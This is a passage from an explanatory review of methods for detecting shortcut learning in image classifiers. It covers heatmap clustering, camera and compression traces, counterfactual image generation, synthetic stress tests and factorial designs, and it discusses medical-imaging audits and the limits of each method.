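- **CelebA Blond:** portraits of people with and without blond hair, where gender is the shortcut.
- **Camelyon17:** microscope images of healthy and cancerous tissue from two hospitals, whose images have different colour casts.
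- **Follicles:** microscope images of ovarian follicles, where size is a naturally occurring shortcut for the stage of growth.

The table shows how well SpRAy picked out the exceptions in the four constructed datasets. The counts of correct images are calculated from the accuracies that Delzer and Bender report.

| Dataset and version | True exceptions | Images SpRAy identified | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
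| Squares, symmetric | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 20 | 42 | 13 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 10 | No usable groups | – |
| Blond, both versions | 20 and 10 | No usable groups | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 20 | 11, all in one class | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 10 | 11 | 9 |

On Follicles, SpRAy was right about size for 76% of the images it labelled as large follicles at the early stage and 63% of those it labelled as small follicles at the later stage.

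SpRAy therefore did well with a simple, obvious shortcut and badly with most others. Surprisingly, it did badly on the watermark even though it became known for finding a copyright tag. That tag was either present or absent, whereas every portrait here had a watermark and only its opacity varied. Gender was harder still because it shows in many small features, such as hair, make-up and chin shape. The models also relied on it less. In the symmetric versions, accuracy on the worst group of test images was 38.2% for Blond and 1.8% for Squares, so the Blond model's heatmaps may have shown less of the shortcut.

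The small number of exceptions also caused problems. Ten portraits can differ in so many ways that their heatmaps form no recognisable group. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, probably because one group was 49 times the size of the other. Delzer and Bender had to try many settings and then draw most of the groups by hand on two-dimensional maps. The best layer for computing the heatmaps was an early one for Squares and one near the end for the other datasets. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have found the same groups.

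Some of SpRAy's failures in this test could be useful in a real audit. In Camelyon17, it grouped images by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, and in CelebA Blond it often grouped portraits by background colour. These groupings counted as failures because neither feature was the planted shortcut, but Delzer and Bender suspect that both features had become accidentally correlated with the labels. An auditor would need a separate test, such as adding the bar to images of the other class, to tell whether the models' answers depended on either feature.

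### Traces of the camera and the file format

All these methods rely on a person recognising the shortcut by looking at the method's output, so they fail if the shortcut is invisible. Ordinary photographs contain signals subtler than the planted blur, left by the camera and by the way software saved the file, so the problem may also arise outside artificial tests.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for these signals in the embeddings of 47 image models, including versions of CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. They trained a linear classifier to predict from an embedding how an image had been processed. For some vision-language models, it distinguished six levels of JPEG compression with over 80% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. The changes it recognised can be too subtle for people to see.

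Embeddings also contained information about the camera. Ramos and colleagues masked the central 95% of each image to stop the classifier from using the photograph's subject. The classifier still identified the camera's manufacturer, out of nine, more than 20% of the time for every vision-language model and more than 30% for some, compared with 11% by chance. Without the mask, 70% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours in one CLIP model's embedding came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 53% for a model trained on labels.

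A trace in an embedding becomes a shortcut only if the model uses it. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) showed how this can happen in *Invisible Shortcuts*. They first found that real training data contain the necessary correlations. In a large web collection, for example, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

They then deliberately strengthened such a correlation. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and saved a chosen share of its training images with that setting and the rest with random ones. As the share rose, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell on the ordinary test images but rose on test images with the same link between class and JPEG setting. A developer who drew the test set from the same source as the training set would have seen only the improvement. At 100%, the embeddings of two example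 classes were almost completely mixed, and the images separated by JPEG setting instead.

Stojnić and colleagues measured reliance on the trace by classifying each test image by its nearest neighbours among labelled examples, under two conditions. In the first, examples of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test image, and all other examples had a different one. In the second, examples of the correct class had a different setting, and all the others had the same one as the test image. A model that ignores JPEG settings would be equally accurate in both conditions. The gap in accuracy between them grew as the planted correlation became stronger.

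The effect on a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet data was mild. For a comparable model trained on computer-generated pictures of the same classes, the gap was 2.00 percentage points for JPEG settings and 6.06 for resizing. Models trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, where classes and JPEG settings are more strongly correlated, were consistently more sensitive. CLIP-style models trained on web photographs were also more sensitive when camera settings were more strongly linked to the topic of the caption. Invisible shortcuts therefore occur in models trained on ordinary data, but their effect is far smaller than in the planted cases.

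As with the defect detector described earlier, a heatmap has no single location to highlight when a trace covers the whole image. The test with swapped JPEG settings does detect the trace, but someone has to think of JPEG settings first. They may not need to think of every other trace, because models trained with the JPEG correlation also became better at encoding the resizing factor and the camera's manufacturer and aperture, none of which the researchers had linked to the classes.

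## Counterfactual images

A *counterfactual image* is a version of an image edited as little as possible to change the model's prediction. Unlike a heatmap, it can show which property of a region matters. For example, the edit that turns "arthritis" into "healthy" might widen the gap between the bones, which shows that the model uses the width of the gap, or it might only erase a printed tag, which shows that the model uses the tag. The method can find shortcuts that nobody suspected, and it works on images that the model classifies correctly, so it can also reveal shortcuts that cause no test errors.

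Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, set three requirements. The classifier must assign the edited image to a chosen target class with high probability, the image must stay close to the original, and it must look realistic. We can combine these into one objective. For an image *x* and a target class *y*′, find the edited image *x̃* that minimises

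−log *p*(*y*′ | *x̃*) + λ₁ *d*(*x*, *x̃*) + λ₂ *R*(*x̃*)

Here *p* is the classifier's probability, *d* measures the distance between the two images, and *R* is a penalty that grows as *x̃* looks less like real data. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance among these terms.

Without *R*, the result is usually noise. For example, a radiograph might have 224 × 224 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and in a simple model each pixel might raise or lower the log-odds of arthritis by 0.01 per unit of brightness. Changing all 50,176 pixels by 0.004, each in the direction that raises the log-odds, adds about 2 to the log-odds. This can move the probability from 27% to 73% without a visible difference in the image. Erasing a tag of 20 × 20 pixels might mean changing each of them by 0.5. That edit has a Euclidean size of 10, while the noise has a size of only 0.9, so the closeness term penalises the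 noise less. Researchers call such a noisy image an *adversarial example*. It changes the prediction, but a person learns nothing from looking at it.

The realism term usually comes from a generative model, a network that has learned to produce images like those in a dataset.

### StylEx

*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which builds on the image generator StyleGAN2. The generator's output depends on a long list of numbers called *style coordinates*, many of which each control a single visible property, such as whether a cat's mouth is open.

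A generator trained only on images may leave out details that matter to the classifier, so StylEx includes the classifier in the training:

1. An encoder turns a real image *x* into a list of numbers and attaches the classifier's output for *x*.
2. The generator converts this list into style coordinates, and then into a copy of the image, *x*′.
3. Training adjusts both networks so that *x*′ resembles *x*, a third network can't tell the copies from real images, and the classifier gives *x* and *x*′ the same probabilities.

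A search then looks for the coordinates that move the classifier's output:

1. Take images that the classifier does not assign to class *y*.
2. Raise and lower each coordinate in turn, and record how the score for *y* changes.
3. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
4. Set aside the images on which that change had a large effect, and repeat with the rest.

The last step helps with shortcuts that a model uses only some of the time. For the knee model that relies on the tag in unclear images, the search might pick joint width first and then continue with the unclear images, where the tag matters most.

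Training StylEx with the classifier made a large difference when the classes differed in fine details. Changing up to ten coordinates flipped the prediction for 100% of retinal photographs and 91.2% of leaf photographs (sick or healthy). Without the classifier in training, these figures were 0% and 58.2%, and the generator produced only healthy retinas. On faces, including the classifier made almost no difference. For cats and dogs, which differ in many ways, changing ten coordinates flipped only 25.0% of predictions even with the classifier included, and reaching 94% took 40 coordinates.

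People could also recognise what the coordinates did. When participants described the top coordinate for a classifier of perceived age, all of them used the word "glasses". Glasses could well be a shortcut, and the participants named them without being given a list of possible shortcuts.

### Guiding a diffusion model

StylEx needs a new generator for every classifier, which Augustin and colleagues think takes too much computation when explaining several large models. They instead use a single *diffusion model*, which can be used with many classifiers. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can create new images by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps.

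To edit an existing image, they add noise up to the halfway point of a 200-step process, so that much of the original structure survives. Each step back then works as follows:

1. The diffusion model proposes a slightly cleaner image, with mean *m*.
2. It also estimates the fully clean image, because an ordinary classifier has not learned to handle noisy ones.
3. The classifier's gradient on this estimate gives *g*, the direction that most increases the log-probability of the target class. A second gradient, *h*, gives the direction that most increases the distance from the original.
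4. The method shifts the proposal towards *g* and away from *h*, and draws the next image around the new mean:

*m*′ = *m* + Σ‖*m*‖ (*a* · *g*/‖*g*‖ − *b* · *h*/‖*h*‖)

Σ is the variance of the noise at that step, and *a* and *b* are weights. The formula contains all three parts of the objective, since *m* keeps the image realistic, *g* changes the prediction and *h* limits the edit. Dividing each gradient by its length lets the same weights work for different images and classifiers.

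This still failed for ordinary classifiers. Their gradients are so noisy that the edits were tiny and looked like adversarial examples, even with the diffusion model. Augustin and colleagues therefore add a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial noise, whose gradients correspond better to visible features. They use its gradient but constrain it to lie within a fixed angle of the audited classifier's gradient. If the angle is below 90°, a small step in this direction still raises the audited classifier's score. The drawback for an audit is that some of what appears in the edited image may come from the second classifier.

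Researchers are still trying to fix these weaknesses. *FiRe* (2026) points out that errors in the estimated clean image can make the classifier's gradients unstable. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds the classifier into the diffusion model, with named concepts that users can switch on and off. This makes the edits easier to read, but the method explains the built-in classifier, so it doesn't help someone audit an existing one.

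### Skin-lesion classifiers

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two came from phone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection), two came from academic work (DeepDerm and ModelDerm), and one was modeled on the winner of a 2020 competition. The audit used ordinary clinical photographs and close-up images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for skin.

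A generator trained for each classifier and type of image made two edited versions of a photograph, one that the classifier classifies as benign and one that it classifies as malignant. Comparing these two versions with each other, instead of with the original, helps rule out changes that the generator makes to every image.

They also corrected a flaw in an earlier version of the method. Its realism term compared the generated images with real images that had received the target prediction. If most radiographs that a model classified as arthritic were also dark, the generator might darken its images even if the model ignored brightness. DeGrave and colleagues compared the generated images with real images of every kind, so the realism term no longer rewards this darkening.

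Two dermatologists independently described the differences in each pair, without knowing which image was the "malignant" one or which classifier was involved. They wrote the first 100 descriptions in their own words, and the researchers turned these into a list for the remaining pairs, with room for new entries. The 192 photographs and five classifiers gave 960 pairs. At about 30 minutes per 20 pairs, this comes to roughly 24 hours for each dermatologist.

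The most common difference was the darkness of the lesion, which dermatologists also use. But the classifiers responded to the surrounding skin too:

- **Darker skin around the lesion** pushed predictions towards malignant. It was the second most common difference in clinical photographs, and stood out most for the competition-style model, whose training images showed only light skin.
- **A pinker background** made some classifiers more likely to answer "malignant" and others less likely.
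- **Hair** usually went with benign predictions in the dermatoscope images.
- **Skin grooves** went with benign predictions from Scanoma and ModelDerm.

DeGrave and colleagues checked the pink tint separately by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images. Pinker images made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, consistent with the counterfactuals. This is strong evidence because the test altered real photographs without using a generator. Most of the other attributes have no such check because no reliable tool can change only, say, the pattern of pigment in a lesion.

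The number of pairs in which a difference appears is also only a rough guide to its importance, because that number depends not only on the classifier but also on how often the attribute occurs, how easily the generator can change it and how readily a dermatologist notices it.

### Eyeliner and dark X-rays

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied StylEx to eight tasks involving photographs of the outer eye, photographs of the retina, and chest X-rays. They selected coordinates by counting the images in which changing the coordinate moved the prediction by more than 0.15. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then described each attribute and discussed why it might help the classifier.

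| Prediction | Change that made it more likely | The panel's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens | A known sign of cataract |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age |
| Raised blood sugar | A thinner pale ring around the cornea | The ring is commoner in older people, and the screening programme had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older ones who remained tended to be healthier |
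| Abnormal chest X-ray | A darker image | Portable machines vary more in exposure, and hospitals often use them for sicker patients |

The cataract result helps confirm that the method can find legitimate features. Eyeliner is the clearest shortcut, and it also raised the prediction that the patient was female. A heatmap might have highlighted the eyelid without distinguishing eyeliner from paleness of the eyelid's edge, a separate attribute in the blood-sugar task that the panel thought might be a real sign of disease.

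The panel's explanations are hypotheses about the data, and Lang and colleagues did not test them with new experiments. In predicting race from chest X-rays, collarbone position affected the prediction in the opposite direction from what the panel expected. The panel could also see some attributes changing but couldn't describe or explain them.

### Judging whether the true class changed

A counterfactual shows what a classifier responds to, but someone still has to decide whether it is a shortcut. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, turn this into a simple question. Their method, *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, presents the original and the edited image to a "teacher", who judges whether the true class has changed. For an arthritic knee with a tag, edited until the model answers "healthy",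 there are three main possibilities:

| What the edit changed | What a doctor would say | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Widened the joint and left the tag | The knee now looks healthy | True counterfactual: the model used a proper feature |
| Erased the tag and left the joint | The knee still has arthritis | False counterfactual: the model used a shortcut |
| Widened the joint and erased the tag | The knee now looks healthy | True counterfactual, so the shortcut goes unnoticed |

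The doctor needs to know about knees to make this judgement, but doesn't need to know about machine learning or suspect the tag. The judgement supplies outside information that Lin and colleagues proved the data alone can't provide.

The method also repairs the model by adding each false counterfactual to the training data with its original label, so the data now includes an arthritic knee without a tag. It then retrains the model and repeats the process. Bender and colleagues decide when to stop by the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as true, not by validation accuracy.

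They tested it on the five datasets that Delzer and Bender used for SpRAy. The scores are accuracies averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut.

| Dataset | Original model | Best other repair method | Counterfactual knowledge distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| CelebA Smiling | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| CelebA Blond | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
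| Follicles | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

In the follicle images, the first counterfactuals changed the follicle's size, which is the shortcut. After the repair, the counterfactuals changed the cells inside the follicle, which define the stage of growth. On Squares and Smiling, the method worked even when the shortcut matched the label in every training image, which left no exceptions to find by error clustering.

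These results depend on a very good teacher. In most experiments the teacher was an "oracle", a network trained on data without the planted correlation. Someone whose model has an unknown shortcut would not have such a network, and someone who had one could use it in place of the faulty model. Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher only on Squares, with a weaker correlation and a single round of retraining. The human improved the model, while a teacher that answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance. This is encouraging, but judging the brightness of a square is much easier than judging a tissue sample.

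### Where the edits mislead

A generator can't reveal a shortcut that it can't draw. In an extreme case, StylEx's generator, trained on retinal images without the classifier, never drew the signs of disease. Lang and colleagues warn that StyleGAN works well on standardised images but can struggle when backgrounds, poses and distances vary widely. DeGrave and colleagues say that their audit gives little information about features that rarely appear, such as patches stuck on the skin. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* (2025), eye specialists could hardly tell edited images from real ones, but a realistic image can still leave out a detail that the classifier uses.

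The realism term can also hide a shortcut. If every arthritic knee in the data has a tag, the term penalizes an image of an arthritic knee without one, so the generator may change the joint and the tag together. The results on Squares and Smiling show that this doesn't always happen, but in both cases the shortcut is easy to draw separately from the proper feature.

Edits that change several things at once are hard to interpret, even when the generator can draw each change. In the skin audit, DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the darker background represented darker skin or dimmer lighting. Either would be worrying, but they need different repairs. Delzer and Bender explain that clean edits are hard to get because each should ideally change one concept and stop just past the point where the prediction flips, but must also be large enough for a person to see. Each image also needs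 several different edits, because one may not reveal everything the model uses.

The measure of closeness affects which shortcuts appear. Bender and colleagues report that some older methods are biased towards features that cover few pixels, which fits their comparison of generators. With ACE, one of these methods, the repair worked nearly as well as with their own choice of generator on the Smiling portraits (79.4% against 79.6%), where the shortcut is a small watermark. It brought no improvement on Squares, where the shortcut is the brightness of the whole background, or on Camelyon17, where it is a colour cast. Shortcuts that cover the whole image are therefore a weak point for counterfactual images, as they are for heatmaps. If the shortcut is an invisible trace, such as a JPEG setting, the edited image might look identical to the original, and a person could not tell the edit from adversarial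 noise.

Finally, an edit explains only one prediction. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) warns that even a realistic edit may exploit a local quirk of the classifier that reveals little about its behaviour elsewhere, and that most earlier methods have no safeguard against this. In a milder example from *Explaining in Style*, the five attributes that most affected the predicted age of one face differed from those with the largest average effect, so an auditor who saw only that face would misjudge what the classifier generally uses. Applying the same change to many images, as StylEx does when it ranks its coordinates, shows how widely the effect holds.

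## Stress tests with synthetic images

When a shortcut agrees with the label in every collected image, testers have to create images in which the two disagree. Counterfactual methods do this by using the classifier to find edits that change its prediction. In a stress test, the tester instead chooses properties that shouldn't affect the label, such as the background or camera angle, generates images that vary them, and counts the model's errors.

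### Rendered scenes

A 3D renderer gives the tester the most control. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that takes 3D models of objects and a set of environments. The user chooses what to vary, such as pose, zoom, lighting or background. The tool renders the combinations, runs the model being tested on each image and reports which settings cause errors.

Leclerc and colleagues used synthetic images to test a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Its accuracy on a coffee mug fell when the inside of the mug was visible. Mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so they suspected that the network relied on the coffee. They filled the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee and left everything else unchanged. The network gave the same answer for every mixture at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee,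 and adding water shifted its answers towards "bucket".

This is good evidence that the contents matter, because nothing else in the scene changed. But the network recognised the mug in only 13.4% of plain renderings on a white background, compared with 42% of real ImageNet mugs, so its answers may have been unusually easy to change.

Rendering can also produce combinations that are unlikely to appear in photographs. When Leclerc and colleagues gave everyday objects the skin of a zebra, crocodile or other animal, accuracy fell by 90–95% on images that the network had classified correctly before the change. Other failures occurred only when two changes were combined. For example, the network usually recognised an orange at twice its normal size, but failed when the enlarged orange was in front of one particular mountain landscape.

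### Generate, caption and generate again

Rendering requires a 3D model of every object, whereas a text-to-image model needs only a prompt. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, use one to search for failures without listing them in advance:

1. Generate many images of a class from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and measure how often the classifier makes a serious mistake.
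2. Group the misclassified images by the wrong answer and by visual similarity.
3. Use a captioning model to describe each group.
4. Generate new images from the description, and check whether the failure rate rises.
5. Shorten the description to find the part that matters.

Domino also describes groups of errors, but step 4 tests the description on fresh images.

Wiles and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 by generating images of flies until each prompt had produced 20 that the model mistook for bees. This took about 1.4 million images with the plain prompt and 2,800 with "it is on a flower" added. The addition raised the error rate from 0.0014%, which is too low to measure with any ordinary test set, to 0.72%, about 500 times as high. The rate of all serious mistakes rose from 0.48% to 4.11%.

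The increase is more informative than the rates. The same network failed on 8% of the real flies in ImageNet's test set, so the generated flies were probably easier, more typical examples.

The search can also miss a worse failure if the generator rarely produces images that trigger it. For Persian cats, the search found that a green background raised the rate of "snow leopard" predictions to 0.0032%. When Wiles and colleagues prompted the generator for cats walking in snow, the rate was 0.016%, five times as high.

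### When a prompt changes more than one thing

In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate images of a plate in the grass. An ImageNet classifier got only 2% of them right. The grass may not be the only reason, because most plates in ImageNet have food on them and almost all the generated plates were empty.

To fix this, they used *textual inversion*, which adds a new "word" to the generator's vocabulary without changing the generator itself. Training adjusts the list of numbers that represents the word until prompts containing it produce images like the training images of one class. With this word in place of "plate", moving the plates to grass lowered accuracy only from 90% to 75%, while asking for empty plates lowered it to 6%. Real photographs of plates with and without food, on a table and in the grass, supported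 the same explanation.

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) starts from real test photographs instead. One model captions a photograph, a language model changes one thing in the caption, and an image editor makes the matching change while trying to preserve the rest. The change can affect the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the style of the picture. A filter removes captions that change the labelled object.

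Replacing the huskies with schnauzers in one photograph stopped a ResNet-50 from recognising a dog sled, even though the breed is irrelevant to the label. Across 15 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 79.86% on the original photographs to 74.01% on the edited ones.

### Combinations of attributes

Some failures appear only when several attributes change together. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) built prompts for minivans from five attributes: viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. Of the 18,720 possible combinations, they tested 1,230, chosen so that every set of values for any three attributes appeared at least once.

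One of the worst prompts described a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. VGG16, an older network, classified 25% of these images as snowplows. ViT-B/16 performed well when only one attribute changed, but labeled 300 of 1,000 images with the full combination as snowplows. Snowplows are often orange and surrounded by snow, and a rear view hides the plow.

### An experiment with eight images

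*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) proposes choosing the combinations with a *fractional factorial design*, a standard way to study several factors without testing every combination. Five factors with two levels each have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and a 2⁵⁻² design uses a quarter of them, or 8.

An eight-run design for five two-level factors starts with all eight combinations of the first three factors, A, B and C, with the levels written as − and +. D is then the product of A and B, and E is the product of A and C. In an invented example, every image shows an arthritic knee. The model uses the bone in front views but relies on the tag in side views, so its loss is high only when a side view has no tag.

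| Image | A: no tag | B: side view | C: dark | D: right knee | E: large knee | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + | 0.1 |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − | 0.1 |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + | 0.1 |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − | 2.1 |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − | 0.1 |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + | 0.1 |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | 0.1 |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | 2.1 |

A factor's *main effect* is the average loss at + minus the average loss at −. For the missing tag, this is (0.1 + 2.1 + 0.1 + 2.1)/4 − (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0. The side view also has an effect of 1.0, and darkness and size have none.

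But the right knee also has an effect of 1.0, although the model's output doesn't depend on which knee is shown. Column D is the product of A and B, so the effect of the right knee can't be separated from the *interaction* between tag and view, the extra effect of the two together. The same eight losses would result if the model failed on untagged right knees, or on side views of right knees. Testing all 32 images would distinguish these explanations, because untagged side views would then be equally common among left and right knees.

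Statisticians grade designs by *resolution*. A resolution III design mixes some main effects with two-factor interactions. A resolution IV design keeps main effects separate from these interactions, and a resolution V design also keeps the interactions separate from one another. Sarkar calls the eight-image design resolution IV and writes that it keeps main effects unconfounded, but it is resolution III because setting D to AB mixes the main effect of D with the interaction between A and B.

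Eight images are enough for four factors. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives an example in which the fourth factor is the product of the other three, so main effects are not confounded with two-factor interactions. The statistical software company SAS recommends resolution V when resources allow. For five factors, this takes 16 images, with the fifth factor set to the product of the other four. Generating eight more images takes little extra work, so there is rarely a good reason to accept the confounded effects of a smaller design.

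### Analysis of variance

Sarkar decides which factors matter with *analysis of variance*, or ANOVA. It groups the images by the level of one factor and compares two quantities:

*F* = variation between the groups' average losses / variation within the groups

Each variation is a sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom. In the knee example, grouping by tag gives 2.0/1 between the groups and 4.0/6 within them, so *F* = 3.0. Under the usual assumptions, chance alone would produce a value at least this high about 13% of the time, so eight images are too few to confirm even this large effect.

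Sarkar's audits used 5,000 and 400 images, not eight, and balanced the factors, so they test the analysis but not the claim that it needs fewer images.

In the first experiment, a network learned to classify drawings of squares, ellipses and hearts. Sarkar planted two problems in its training data. Horizontal position matched the shape perfectly, with squares on the left and hearts on the right, and only 5 of 40 orientations appeared. All five factors were significant in the audit:

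| Factor | What Sarkar planted | *F* |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Nothing (this is the label) | 219.7 |
| Orientation | Missing orientations | 45.9 |
| Size | Nothing | 5.8 |
| Horizontal position | Shortcut | 2.1 |
| Vertical position | Nothing | 1.5 |

The list includes both planted problems, but also size and vertical position. Under Sarkar's stated rule, a factor that shouldn't matter but has a significant effect is a shortcut unless it is a coverage problem. However, size may have an effect just because small shapes are harder to recognise.

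The shortcut's low score points to a more serious weakness, which is that the analysis can miss a shortcut even when a network relies on nothing else. A network that used only position would classify everything on the left as a square and everything on the right as a heart. With balanced test images, it would be right a third of the time at every position, so the average loss would hardly vary and *F* would be close to 1. The tag-only knee model has the same property. Finding such a shortcut reliably requires analyzing position and shape together. Sarkar acknowledges that interactions may require a multi-way analysis and larger designs.

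Adding images aimed at the two problems raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%. But the same number of images drawn at random from all combinations raised it to 82.4%, and another form of random sampling raised it to 85.1%. Sarkar treats both random samples as reference points because they use the full balanced collection. Still, someone who can generate any combination may not need to diagnose the model to repair it.

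The second experiment tested a network that outlines objects in computer-drawn scenes. Its training scenes all had plain backgrounds, and background complexity had by far the highest *F*, 89.8. After a repair that penalised the network for responding to selected factors, *F* for background complexity fell to 9.8, but *F* for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. Sarkar concludes that the network's sensitivity moved from one factor to another. That is possible, but because *F* is a ratio, a tiny difference between camera angles can produce a large *F* when little error remains. The repaired network had very little error, scoring 0.998 out of 1 for overlap with the correct outlines.

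### A fault of the model or of the image

A failure on a synthetic image may come from the generator rather than the classifier. If someone asks for a fly on a flower and the generator draws a bee, "bee" is the correct label. Wiles and colleagues found that their generator drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time even for unambiguous prompts. The rate of bee errors was half that, 0.72%, and an error rate this low is weak evidence of a flaw in the classifier until someone has looked at the images.

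The generator can also make the wrong factor look responsible. In Sarkar's third experiment, changing the drawing style also changed the size of the shapes. This raised *F* for style from 2.4 to 7.1 and lowered it for size from 11.4 to 3.6.

**Human labels** reveal the clearest faults. Prabhu and colleagues showed 50 of their edited images to 15 people, who judged the original label still plausible 95% of the time. Most of the edits therefore seem sound, but faulty ones could still account for much of the measured 5.85-point drop in accuracy. If 5% of the images no longer show the labelled object, a classifier that is 80% accurate could lose 4 points on them without making a real mistake. They also passed the original photographs through the generator without editing them, and accuracy stayed at 79.86%. The generator's processing therefore doesn't explain the drop, though bad edits still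 could.

Using a second classifier to check what the synthetic images show is cheaper than having people label them. ConvNeXt-B, a newer network, misclassified only 1% of Metzen and colleagues' images of orange minivans as snowplows, compared with 25% for VGG16, so most of the images must show a recognisable minivan. The check works less well when both classifiers fail, because they may share a shortcut.

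**Real photographs that match the description** are the strongest check on a failure found with generated images. Metzen and colleagues found 16 photographs that fitted the minivan description. VGG16 called 8 of them snowplows, which confirms the failure. ConvNeXt-B called 6 of them snowplows, although it had almost never made this mistake on the generated images. Anyone comparing the two networks by their failure rates on generated images would have badly overestimated the difference.

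Leclerc and colleagues rebuilt some of their rendered scenes in a real room and photographed them. For each object, they chose five scenes that the network had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified. The results on the photographs agreed with those on the renderings 85% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as the hammer.

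The evidence for the fly on a flower is more mixed. With 30 images per prompt from another generator, DALL·E 2, bee errors rose from zero to nine. With 30 real photographs per search from Google Images, they rose from zero to two. If we assigned those two errors at random among the 60 photographs, both would be in the flower group about 25% of the time.

Small samples remain a problem in recent work. *SABRE* (2026), an automated stress test for vision-language models, includes a control with 20 cases made from real photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 30% on them and 26% on the generated cases. The similar scores are encouraging, but 6 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 12% to 54%.

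Synthetic images can be easier or harder for models than real ones. *What's in Common?* (2025), a test of reasoning across several scenes, found that models generally did worse on its synthetic images, possibly because of unusual details such as a rubber duck as large as a remote control.

The opposite case is more dangerous for an audit, because a model can pass the test without being reliable. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports that a classifier trained only on pictures from Qwen's image generator was 97.9% accurate on new pictures from the same generator but 9.9% accurate on real photographs. This is probably because the generated classes were much easier to tell apart than real ones. A stress test built from such pictures could miss most of a model's failures.

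## Describing failures in words

Anyone who wants to generate more images of a failure or search for real photographs of it first needs a description. Domino gets one by matching a cluster's average image to a bank of phrases. Later methods replace the cluster with captions, a language model's guesses about likely causes, or a direction in a space shared by images and text.

### A direction from errors to correct answers

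Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for one direction in CLIP's embedding space that separates a model's errors from its correct answers. They treat each class separately:

1. Run held-out images through the audited model and record which ones it gets right.
2. Embed the images with CLIP, and train a linear classifier to predict from the embedding whether the model was right. The classifier's weights *w* point from the images the model tends to get wrong towards those it tends to get right.
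3. Write a generic reference caption, such as "a photo of a person", and a list of specific ones, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache".
4. Embed the captions too. Score each specific caption *c* against the reference *r* by *w* · (*c* − *r*)/‖*c* − *r*‖, and report the captions with the lowest scores.

Like a similar step in Domino, subtracting the reference removes what the whole class shares.

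In one test, the audited model judged age from portraits, and its training data contained too many old men and young women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images that the linear classifier flagged as likely errors. To test the captions, Jain and colleagues used 20 groups of five classes and removed many training images of one class per group, such as beavers from the aquatic mammals. The caption naming that class ranked first in 80% of the groups. This is much better than the 20% expected from guessing, but there were only five captions to choose from, and the right one was always among them.

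The method returns a direction for every class, even if the errors have nothing in common. Jain and colleagues therefore check how well the linear classifier predicts errors on images it hasn't seen. This accuracy rose with the strength of the correlation they planted. But the method finds only one direction per class, so it blends unrelated failures within a class.

One audit examined a model that looks for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Among patients without fluid, the images flagged as likely errors were darker and blurrier. Many were taken from front to back, a position that hospitals can use when a patient is too ill to stand. Front-to-back images made up 38% of the images without fluid, 55% of the model's errors and 60% of the flagged images. The flagged images were therefore only slightly more uniform than the errors, and naming the pattern took some knowledge of radiography.

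### Testing a classifier on text alone

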